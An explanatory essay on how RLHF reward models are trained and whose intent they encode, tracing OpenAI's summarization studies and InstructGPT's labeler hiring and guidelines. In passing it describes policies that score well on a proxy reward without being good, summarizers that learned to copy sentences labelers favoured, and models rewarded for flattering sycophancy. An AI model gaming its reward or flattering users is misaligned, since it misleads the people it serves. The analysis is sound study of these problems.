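# Labelers and end users: whose intent a reward model learns

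## How a reward model is trained and who takes part

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Paid workers called labelers compare answers, following guidelines written by the developer, the organization that builds the system. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to the labelers' choices so that it can score any answer, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. The labelers usually did not ask the questions whose answers they judge.

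*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a model meant to act on its users' intentions. One of the paper's example prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career," which the researchers made up based on what people typed into OpenAI's models. Someone who types this knows things the prompt leaves out, such as what the job is, how long the boredom has lasted, and whether quitting is an option. Or the user may be a programmer who isn't bored at all and is testing an idea for a career-coaching app. The labeler sees only the prompt and some answers to it. Suppose one answer is a list of five short suggestions, and another is longer and warmer and opens by suggesting that the user may be in the wrong profession. The labeler picks one, and the training data records it as the better answer.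 Does a reward model trained on such picks encode the intent of the user, the labeler, or the organization that wrote the guidelines?

### Demonstrations, comparisons, optimization

After pretraining on web text, a language model does little except continue the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Lambert treats the three steps OpenAI used for InstructGPT as the canonical way to turn such a model into an assistant.

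In the first step, labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate these demonstrations. The resulting model can already answer questions. It is the starting version of the policy, the term for the language model being trained.

The second step produces the reward model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and labelers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. They then took the language model from the first step, removed the layer that turns its internal state into predicted words, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and answer. Comparisons are more practical to collect than further demonstrations because people can tell a good answer from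 a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. But a comparison is only relative. As Lambert points out, labelers can prefer an answer to the others shown even if it is incorrect.

No labeler takes part in the third step. The policy receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The core of the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximized is

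r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π is the probability of the answer under the current policy, π₀ its probability under the model from the first step, and β sets the weight of the second term, which penalizes drift from that model. The score is only a proxy for what people would choose, and a policy optimized hard enough for it ends up with answers that score well without being good. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to those it gave before. The developer can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting a new reward model to them.

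By 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Lambert sets it beside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Others have a language model make the comparisons. The puzzle about labelers remains without a separate reward model, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, extends almost all of his analysis of their role to DPO and similar methods.

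### From labels to scores

Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. The training data contain only pairs, with a winner and a loser, and the scores come from an assumption about how pairs and scores hang together. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden strength p, a positive number, and puts the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 at p1/(p1 + p2). If the strength is written as e to the power of a score r, this becomes

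P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers either one is one half. If one response scores 1 point higher, the probability that it is preferred is about 0.73, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a single score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

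Training means searching for parameters that make the labelers' actual choices probable. For one comparison the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. In the second case, the parameters change strongly to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

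It is worth working out where these pushes come to rest. Suppose 100 labelers judge the same two answers, 75 of them favour answer 1, and d stands for the score difference r1 − r2. The total loss is

L(d) = −75 · ln sigmoid(d) − 25 · ln sigmoid(−d)

and its derivative is 100 · sigmoid(d) − 75. That is zero when sigmoid(d) = 0.75, which means d = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The same steps work for any share s of labels: the best-fitting difference is ln(s/(1 − s)), the log odds of the labels. An even split gives 0, and 90 against 10 gives ln 9, about 2.20. If all 100 agree there is no best value, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and something else has to stop it, such as ending the training early.

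Real data have fewer labels per comparison than this. Ouyang and colleagues had only one labeler judge most comparisons, to save money, so their reward model almost never had a 75-to-25 split on one pair to learn from. It had to combine information from similar prompts and answers instead. A perfectly flexible model with plenty of labels would reach the log odds, and an actual reward model, which is trained to fit the same kind of labels, gets somewhere near them on average.

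The calculation also uses only the counts, 75 and 25. If 75 of 100 labelers pick the short list in the example about career enthusiasm, those 75 may just like short lists. Or all 100 may have tried to guess what the writer wanted, and 75 guessed a list. Or the guidelines may have contained a rule against rambling, which 75 labelers applied and 25 forgot. The difference is 1.10 in each case, and the policy gets the same push toward short lists. A single label can also combine taste, guesswork and rules, and the label doesn't record how much each contributed.

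Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, extend the problem to labels that reflect no preference at all. In their own 75% example, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, in which case training on it is defensible. But people also answer questions on which they have no opinion, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and their choices shift with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Random utility models, including Bradley-Terry, do not distinguish these cases from real preferences. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. They accept that labels probably do reflect stable preferences where one answer is plainly better. They are concerned about judgments that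 depend on values or on an undefined word, such as "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, so they could easily disagree on a request for career advice even if each was perfectly consistent.

### The parties and what they want

The end user is the person who uses the finished system and whose request the answer should serve. Often a customer, a person or firm that builds a product on the developer's model, stands between the developer and the end user. The maker of the career-coaching app would be a customer. The labeler judges the answers. The guideline author writes the instructions that the labeler follows, and is normally a researcher on the developer's staff. When the developer buys labels from an outside vendor, the developer and vendor agree on the instructions. Lambert describes the resulting documents as intricate,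 full of corner cases and priorities. One person can have several of these roles. For example, a customer who types in a request to test the product is also the end user at that moment.

The participants' aims overlap but are not the same. Ouyang and colleagues note, for example, that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may well not want. A coaching app that charges by the month has some reason to prefer answers that bring users back, whereas a user with a dull job would rather be done with the subject. The labeler presumably wants to finish the task and have the result accepted. The guideline author needs labels consistent enough to train on, which favours rules that are easy to apply. The developer has to serve very different customers with one model. Ouyang and colleagues remark that applications carry different levels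 of risk, so when a model should refuse a request depends on the product.

### What a labeler's choice can express

A labeler who picks the short list may be doing any of three things. They may be stating a preference by choosing the answer they would like to get. They may be inferring an intent, concluding from the prompt alone that its writer, who asked for five ideas, wanted a list. Or they may be following the guidelines, in which case they would pick the short list even if they found it dull and suspected that the writer needed some sympathy.

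OpenAI's guidelines called for all three. In the published excerpt, which comes from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, the researchers told labelers to infer the user's intent and favor answers that followed it, even where the user had asked the question badly. They also set their own criteria. Answers should not ramble or invent context, and for most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness came ahead of helpfulness. For borderline cases, they told labelers to imagine being the person who needed help and offered a guiding question, "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". The answer depends on the labeler's own preference, or at best on what the labeler would prefer in that person's position.

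Coyne draws a related distinction between three roles that a developer can give to labelers: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. In evidence, a label is testimony about something other than the designers' own views, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive, so a designer who disagrees has reason to reconsider. In authority, labelers settle the matter because of whom they represent, even when there is no correct answer. Following guidelines fits extension. Inferring intent fits evidence, because the label is about what one stranger wanted. A labeler's own taste is harder to place. It can serve as evidence of what people like, but on Coyne's account it has authority only when the labelers are a random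 or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by them.

When instructions don't specify the labeler's role, Coyne expects a "fragmented hodgepodge" of labels, some following the designers, some an outside standard and some the labeler's own view. His example is OpenAI's instruction to ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether labelers should apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. He bases his prediction on the text of the guidelines, not on observing labelers, so how often they face this conflict remains unknown. In September 2026, Lambert still considered it an open question in the field whether professional labelers follow their instructions or "their innate values".

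When the person who asked a question also judges the answer, nobody has to guess what the question meant. This is a first-person rating, and a judgment by anyone else is a third-person rating. However, Lambert reports a question, inspired by InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers, given the danger of sycophancy, since people reward answers that flatter them or agree with them. Lambert considers splitting the roles impractical in longer conversations, which have to continue in real time from whichever answer the judge picks. A first-person rating also doesn't always come from an end user, because a labeler may make up a question just to have something to judge, without needing the answer.

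To find out whose intent a reward model encodes, one has to ask who wrote the prompts in its comparisons, who judged the answers, and who set the standard for a better answer. For a real request in InstructGPT's data, like the one about career enthusiasm, an OpenAI customer wrote the prompt, a contractor judged the answers, and OpenAI's researchers set the standard. A standard can also refer to somebody else's wishes. When researchers instruct labelers to follow the user's intention, they set the standard themselves but ask for the user's view rather than their own. Coyne allows for such nested cases and concludes that the developer should then choose labelers for their skill at tracking what the standard refers to, here the wishes of users, rather than for how closely they agree with the researchers.

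## OpenAI's summarization models: labelers who disagreed with the researchers

In a 2019 experiment, labelers strongly preferred a set of machine-written summaries that OpenAI's researchers thought fairly poor. After that, the researchers began training labelers to agree with them.

### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In two of them the model continued an excerpt from a book, and labelers chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from the forum site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The closest thing to an end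 user in the summarization tasks is someone who might read the summary instead of the text, since the journalists and Reddit users who wrote the texts weren't asking a model for anything.

The labelers were freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Each saw a text with four outputs and picked the best, and the researchers fitted the reward model with a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

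P(output b is best) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

The researchers explained each task to Scale through short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into the freelancers' work and removed the freelancers who did badly on them. So Scale mostly checked freelancers against its own trusted labelers, and only sometimes against the researchers.

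For the summaries, most of the labeling happened while the policy was training. Labelers judged the current policy's outputs, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times. This kept the reward model up to date as the policy changed, but it required very fast labeling. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's choices.

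With 5,000 labels, the trained model's book continuations beat the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. An accident showed how strongly a clear written rule could affect the result. The researchers had told labelers on the happiness task never to choose sexually explicit text. One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward while still keeping the policy close to natural language, and the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

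The researchers had given labelers no rule about copying. They asked for summaries that were useful and accurate and made sense on their own, and described a summary as bad if it contained information that wasn't in the text. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

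Ziegler and colleagues gave two compatible explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model sometimes copied sentences, and because these were true to the text, labelers rewarded them and training made them more frequent. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. A labeler who cared about accuracy therefore had good reason to favour the copies.

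Labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that a shortcut was the reason. A labeler can work quickly by mainly checking whether each sentence appears in the text. If most labelers take the same shortcut, its effect on the log odds that a reward model learns is indistinguishable from that of a real preference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the public announcement of the work, reported success in matching the labelers' preferences and added that "those preferences did not always match our own".

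The shortcut remains an inference, since nobody watched the labelers work. The agreement rates offer some weak support. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same one of four 46% of the time, while a labeler and a researcher did so 38% of the time. On happy continuations the order was reversed, with 38% between labelers and 44% between a labeler and a researcher. A habit common among labelers but not researchers would produce the Reddit pattern. However, these estimates rest on 100 comparisons per task, with a margin of 5 points on the researcher figures, and all the outputs came from the original model, before training had made copying the norm. (Ziegler and colleagues attribute the 38% and 46% to researcher-labeler pairs in their main text, apparently by a slip, since the full breakdown in their appendix gives them for pairs of labelers.)

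### Why careful judges disagree too

The researchers often disagreed among themselves. Two of them picked the same Reddit summary 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to the task. A person may have a clear idea of whether a summary is accurate, grammatical and free of repetition, and whether it covers the important points. But the four summaries on the screen often all had faults, and the judge had to decide whether, say, a wrong detail was worse than a missing one. The instructions gave no weights for these faults, and honest people weigh them differently from one another, or from one day to the next.

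Careless labelers were hard to detect, because a low agreement rate could mean either haste or a different sense of what matters. Averaging more labels reduces random disagreement, but not habits that most labelers share. The researchers often labeled outputs themselves to check a model, since they knew they would do the task honestly. But they were uneasy about publishing those judgments and reported only the accuracy counts. For later work, they suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems or correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

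### Training labelers to agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarizing Reddit posts, using larger models. They defined the task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. Coyne calls this role extension. They described the 2019 result as a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and the quality the labelers had judged, and made two changes in response.

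The researchers switched from collecting labels during training to collecting them in large batches. They sent labelers a batch of comparisons, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and then sent another batch. This left time to check the labels.

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early hires before writing instructions for everyone else. They recruited new labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies and gave them paid training, in which the labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They then kept in touch with the labelers through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons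 came from a common pool, so that the researchers could compare labelers with one another. The researchers also occasionally did the task again themselves to measure each labeler's agreement with them, and they fired the weakest performers.

The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. There were no fixed rules for trading them off, and the researchers told labelers they would learn how "through practice and feedback on our website". Part of the standard therefore existed only in the researchers' reactions to particular labels.

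Agreement between labelers and researchers rose a good deal. Stiennon and colleagues estimated it at 73% ± 3% across the whole training set. On the comparisons the researchers had labeled most often, which were pairs of summaries from one of the smaller models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time.

| Who chose the same Reddit summary | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
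|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 50% |
| Two labelers | 46% ± 2% | 69% ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% ± 5% | 77% ± 2% |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5% | 73% ± 4% |

The two columns have different levels of chance agreement, but a rough correction is to ask how far each pair got from chance toward perfect agreement:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For two researchers, this gives 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. For a researcher and a labeler, it rises from 0.17 to 0.54. The studies used different models, and the later one left out comparisons on which someone had no preference, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Still, researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, while labelers' agreement with researchers rose from well below that level to about the same level.

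The researchers' standard also affected which reward model they chose. For each labeler, they estimated how confident a label had to be for them to agree with it 80% of the time, and they chose between reward models using only labels above that threshold. On the summaries used for the 77% figure, the larger reward model's choices matched the researchers' 78% of the time and individual labelers' 71%. A reward model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their individual errors, and this one's choices were at least as close to the researchers' as to a typical labeler's.

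The new policies copied much less. About 46% of the word pairs in the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries matched word pairs in the post, in the same order, slightly below the 49% for a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The labelers' training may not explain the drop, because Stiennon and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the imitation model. When Ziegler and colleagues did that in 2019, with the old labelers, the model copied only 6% of its sentences whole from Reddit posts. The 2019 labelers preferred the pure copier to that model on 80% of posts, so their taste did differ from the researchers'. It's unclear how much of the later improvement came from better labels, because the team also changed the models' starting point and size.

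### The reader nobody asked

Better agreement with the researchers means that the labels followed the researchers' standard more closely, but it is not direct evidence about the people who would read the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could see only the summary. They had labelers write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which helped expose ambiguous wording. But the labelers were paid to act as readers. Neither study gave the summaries to people who wanted to know what a post said and asked whether they had found out.

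One of the hardest comparisons in the study shows why this could matter. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14. She fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions the trouble with the bridal party but also says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never expressed. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post, mentioning only her fear of turning into "a blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. Someone deciding whether to open the post and offer advice might prefer the broader summary despite its mistake, while someone who will reply without reading further needs the accurate one.

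Length raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its announcement of the 2020 work, acknowledged that the preferred length may depend on what a summary is for. The labelers tended to like longer summaries, and the models came to write the longest the researchers allowed. Once Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time, so length didn't fully explain their preference. But the reward model favoured length more than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model did so 63% of the time.

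The researchers may nonetheless have chosen better summaries for readers than readers could have chosen themselves. Someone who sees only a fluent summary will be satisfied with it even if it contains an invented detail, while a judge who also has the original and enough time will catch the invention. On this view, the 2019 labelers failed readers because they hurried, and training them to judge as the researchers did protected readers. After discussing a comparison with each other, researchers agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that careful attention resolves many disagreements, though some of the agreement may come from colleagues persuading one another.

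A check on news articles supports this reply. Trained labelers in the 2020 study still preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary, rating the opening 6.23 on average and the summary 5.54 on a 7-point scale. To see whether this was an error, the researchers looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the opening scored at least 3 points higher. In 13 the human-written summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it had added information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. A reader with only the summary would probably have missed both faults. Some of the 2019 labelers' enthusiasm for copied news may also have been sound judgment rather than carelessness.

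The reply is persuasive for accuracy, which is a matter of fact that the researchers were better placed to judge. It is weaker for length and coverage, which depend on what the reader wants to do. Even for accuracy, it assumes that readers would agree with the researchers after reading the original, and the team could have tested that by asking some readers. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but considered it probably wrong to treat researchers' labels as the "gold standard" in tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they wrote, people from the affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as labelers.

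### A written standard for books

The guidelines for a later project show how much a developer can settle in writing. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize whole novels. A model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the book. The team trained labelers in much the same way as before and kept many of the same people. Their guidelines had three main criteria:

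- Coverage: the summary should contain the important information and leave out small details.
- Accuracy: everything in it should faithfully reflect the passage.
- Coherence: it should make sense to someone who ignores the passage.

A fourth criterion, abstraction, favoured larger arcs and themes over lists of events, and labelers could decide how much weight to give it. The researchers also set conventions, such as a preference for the present tense.

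This time the researchers asked labelers to judge how good each summary was for its length. If one summary had 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another had 200, labelers were to prefer whichever made better use of its length. Wu and colleagues report that length then had no significant effect on ratings. The rule is sensible and makes labels more consistent, but it also means that labelers no longer expressed a view on how long a summary should be, which a reader may well care about.

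Under another rule, which had a clearer drawback, labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which might be a short passage or a string of earlier summaries, and not with the part of the book it covered. The researchers would have preferred to use the book itself, but their models could take in only a limited amount of text, and the simpler rule made the labelers' work easier. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model, working from the passage alone, wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage". A labeler following the rule would have had little reason to object, but a reader of the finished summary would be misled about the plot.

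For the final test, Wu and colleagues did have labelers read the books. They chose 40 popular titles from 2020, and two labelers read each one, which took more than 12 hours on average, then wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries. The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. Because they had read the book, they could spot errors that had gone unnoticed in the earlier comparisons, but they also had the least need of a summary.

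Wu and colleagues asked "what or who should we align our models to?" They thought this was relatively easy to answer for summaries and harder for tasks where people disagree about good behaviour. OpenAI continued to train labelers for InstructGPT, whose users asked for much more than summaries.

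## InstructGPT: how contractors stood in for users

For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected requests from users but had about 40 contractors judge which answers were best. It made the resulting models the default on its API, the service through which customers' software calls its models. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's public announcement, described them as much better at "following user intentions" than GPT-3, the model they came from. Much of the evidence for this claim came from the contractors, who had to infer what a customer intended from the prompt.

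### From the Playground to a reward score

Suppose a customer types "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Ouyang and colleagues made up this prompt to resemble real ones. An early InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, answers. A pop-up message has already told the customer that OpenAI may use prompts to these models for training, and it reappears each time the customer switches to one of them.

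Ouyang and colleagues took customer prompts only from the Playground. They left out production traffic, the requests that customers' finished products sent to the API, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. So if a company built a book-recommendation app, the data could include its developer's test questions but not questions from the app's users.

The researchers removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, and kept at most about 200 from any one customer. Excluding prompts with personal information protects customers, but it may remove some of the prompts that reveal most about what their writers need.

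| Training step | Prompts from customers | Prompts from labelers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,430 | 11,295 | 11% |
| Reward model | 26,584 | 6,623 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 100% |

Four fifths of the reward model's training prompts therefore came from customers. They averaged 5.35 prompts each, which implies roughly 5,000 customers.

The labelers' prompts date mostly from the start of the project. Customers rarely gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which was better at continuing text, so the researchers had to get their first instructions elsewhere. They asked labelers to invent tasks of any kind, as long as the tasks varied, and to write instructions accompanied by several worked examples. They also asked for prompts that matched the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. To keep the applicants anonymous,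 another labeler first rewrote their descriptions as vague tasks. A labeler writing one of these prompts was imagining a user from a description without the particulars. (The demonstration count overstates how many instructions labelers wrote, because the researchers made several training prompts from one instruction by swapping its examples.)

The researchers have their models write between four and nine answers to the science fiction reader's prompt. A contractor reads them one at a time, rating the quality of each from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, gives harmful advice or expresses an opinion. On the next screen, the contractor ranks all the answers from best to worst, and the reward model learns from this ranking.

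If a contractor ranks one list of books first, another second and two tied for last, the four answers make six pairs. The researchers discard the tied pair, which leaves five with a winner and a loser. They process all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them, so a prompt with nine ranked answers counts about as much as a prompt with four. They had first tried shuffling all the pairs into one large dataset. With nine answers, each answer appeared in eight separate training examples, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

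Once trained, the reward model can score any list of books for this prompt. The zero point of its scale also depends on demonstrations that contractors wrote. One reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of every InstructGPT policy, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. The customer contributed only a ten-word question. The training data don't include which books the customer had already read or whether any of the suggestions turned out to be good.

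### Hiring the judges

Ouyang and colleagues hired the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people doing the work full time. Because some prompts touched on controversial or sensitive topics, they wanted labelers who were aware of what different demographic groups preferred and who could spot harmful answers. Their screening test for candidates had four parts:

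- Flagging sensitive text: the researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers for anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent, judgmental or political content. They then measured how often a candidate's labels agreed with theirs.
- Ranking answers: candidates ranked several answers to prompts from the API by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
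- Writing answers to sensitive prompts: the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged a candidate's ratings.
- Self-assessment: candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and the researchers hoped to cover a broad range this way.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. Since the self-assessment was subjective, they made the final choice by judgment, using anonymized results.

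A cutoff of 75% is fairly demanding. When OpenAI's researchers compared summaries in 2020, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a candidate labeler for InstructGPT had to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers had agreed with one another.

Coyne sees the cutoff as a clear sign that the labelers' job was to extend the researchers' own judgment. He thinks the parts of the test about sensitive speech fit this job badly, because they suggest that OpenAI wanted labelers who knew something the researchers did not. A Bangladeshi candidate who flags a remark that the researchers consider harmless may well be right about how people in Bangladesh would take it, but the disagreement lowers the candidate's score. But measuring agreement with the researchers was also a way to catch carelessness, which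 had been a problem in 2019, and the cutoff still allowed a candidate to disagree a quarter of the time.

No part of the test measured whether a candidate could tell what a customer wanted. The ranking part came closest because it used prompts from the API, but the researchers supplied the correct answers, and they were guessing what customers wanted too. To test this directly, they would have needed some customers to explain what they had meant or to rank the answers themselves.

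A developer's choice of which annotators to keep can change the average rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They selected for consistency, while OpenAI selected for agreement with its researchers, so the figure is not an estimate of how much OpenAI's screening changed the labels. The result still makes it hard to treat screening as a neutral quality check.

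Ouyang and colleagues also sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds, and 19 of them, about half the team, replied. Of the nationalities given, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi (about four people each) and 17% American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree. Those who replied may not be typical of the rest of the team. The researchers published no matching survey of OpenAI's customers, so the results can't show how closely the contractors resembled them.

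### Reading a stranger's request

The researchers told labelers to do their best to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Some prompts stated the task outright, while others gave a few examples of the desired pattern or the opening of a text for the model to continue. Labelers often had little evidence of intent, since half of the reward model's training prompts had no more than 64 tokens and a quarter had no more than 20.

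A labeler can usually tell what a prompt asks for, but it is harder to tell which answer its writer would like best. With the question about science fiction, a newcomer may want the famous novels, while someone who has read the genre for twenty years will find that list useless. The labeler can assume a typical reader or choose the list that looks more interesting. Either way, the ranking goes into the data as a judgment about what this customer would prefer.

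The skip rule makes sense, because guesses about baffling prompts would add little except noise. It also removes some of the cases where the labeler's idea of the request is most likely to differ from the customer's. Others remain, since labelers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. A trained reward model has no such rule and scores an answer to any prompt, however unclear.

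Labelers were also generally supposed to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. They sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak, though more than 96% of the data was in English.

The instruction to infer the writer's intent is also hard to apply when a customer is building something for other people. Another of the made-up prompts sets up a conversation with a friendly AI assistant, in which the human asks to cancel a subscription. The writer is probably a developer testing a customer-service bot, and the person who wants to cancel doesn't exist yet. One answer might cancel the subscription at once, while another first offers a discount. The developer may prefer the discount, but most people trying to cancel would presumably prefer to cancel at once. A labeler who follows the instruction literally should side with the developer, but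 can't see what business the developer is in or whether the bot will ever have users.

### Whose view the guidelines asked for

OpenAI begins its published guidelines by telling labelers that a user has submitted a task description. It defines a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. In the more detailed instructions, it asks labelers to consult several points of view.

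| What the guidelines told labelers | What the labeler had to go by |
|---|---|
| Favour an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly | The user's aim, as the labeler infers it |
| Do not assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" is the US president | OpenAI's rule about what users may mean |
| Mark down rambling answers and answers that repeat the question | OpenAI's rule about style |
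| For most tasks, put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness | OpenAI's order of priority |
| If two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, rank lower the one more likely to harm an end user | The labeler's guess about consequences |
| In borderline cases, choose the answer you would rather get from a customer assistant helping you with the task | The labeler's own taste, in an imagined situation |

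Some of OpenAI's rules serve the user's aim, such as the guideline that discourages answers that invent context. If someone asks for a polite reply to an email, the answer shouldn't claim that they are busy this time but free next weekend, because the user never said so. If someone asks for an email to Socrates, the answer may invent details. A labeler might have made this distinction without the rule, but the rule makes it more likely that 40 labelers make it the same way.

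The ban on rambling less obviously helps the user. Most people dislike padding, but a lonely user may enjoy a long answer, and a student may want the question repeated at the top. For ordinary requests, the guidelines settle this in advance, so the labeler doesn't need to consider who is asking.

The rules for trade-offs have an exception that lets a more helpful answer beat a more truthful or harmless one if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. The exception doesn't apply to tasks in high-stakes areas such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. For example, a list of nine excellent science fiction books and one invented title would probably beat a list of ten real books that have little to do with science fiction. If the request were for ten drugs that are safe to take with a particular medicine, a list with one invented drug should lose.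 Labelers still have to judge what counts as "much" and "slightly", and they may disagree about whether a single invented title is a slight fault or ruins the list.

The question about a customer assistant is a reasonable way to guess what a stranger wants if the stranger and the labeler are fairly similar. It works less well for the list of books, because a labeler who loves space battles will imagine wanting books about them.

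The question also brings in a setting, customer assistance, that the user may never have had in mind. Nearly 46% of the reward model's prompts were requests for generated text such as stories and advertisements. One of the illustrative prompts sets up Marv, a chatbot that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. Someone who writes that prompt wants Marv to be rude, but a rude answer is a poor one from a customer assistant. The guidelines reserve the question for borderline cases, and a sensible labeler would probably see that Marv is a joke. But labelers also had to mark whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, so this setting came up well beyond the borderline cases.

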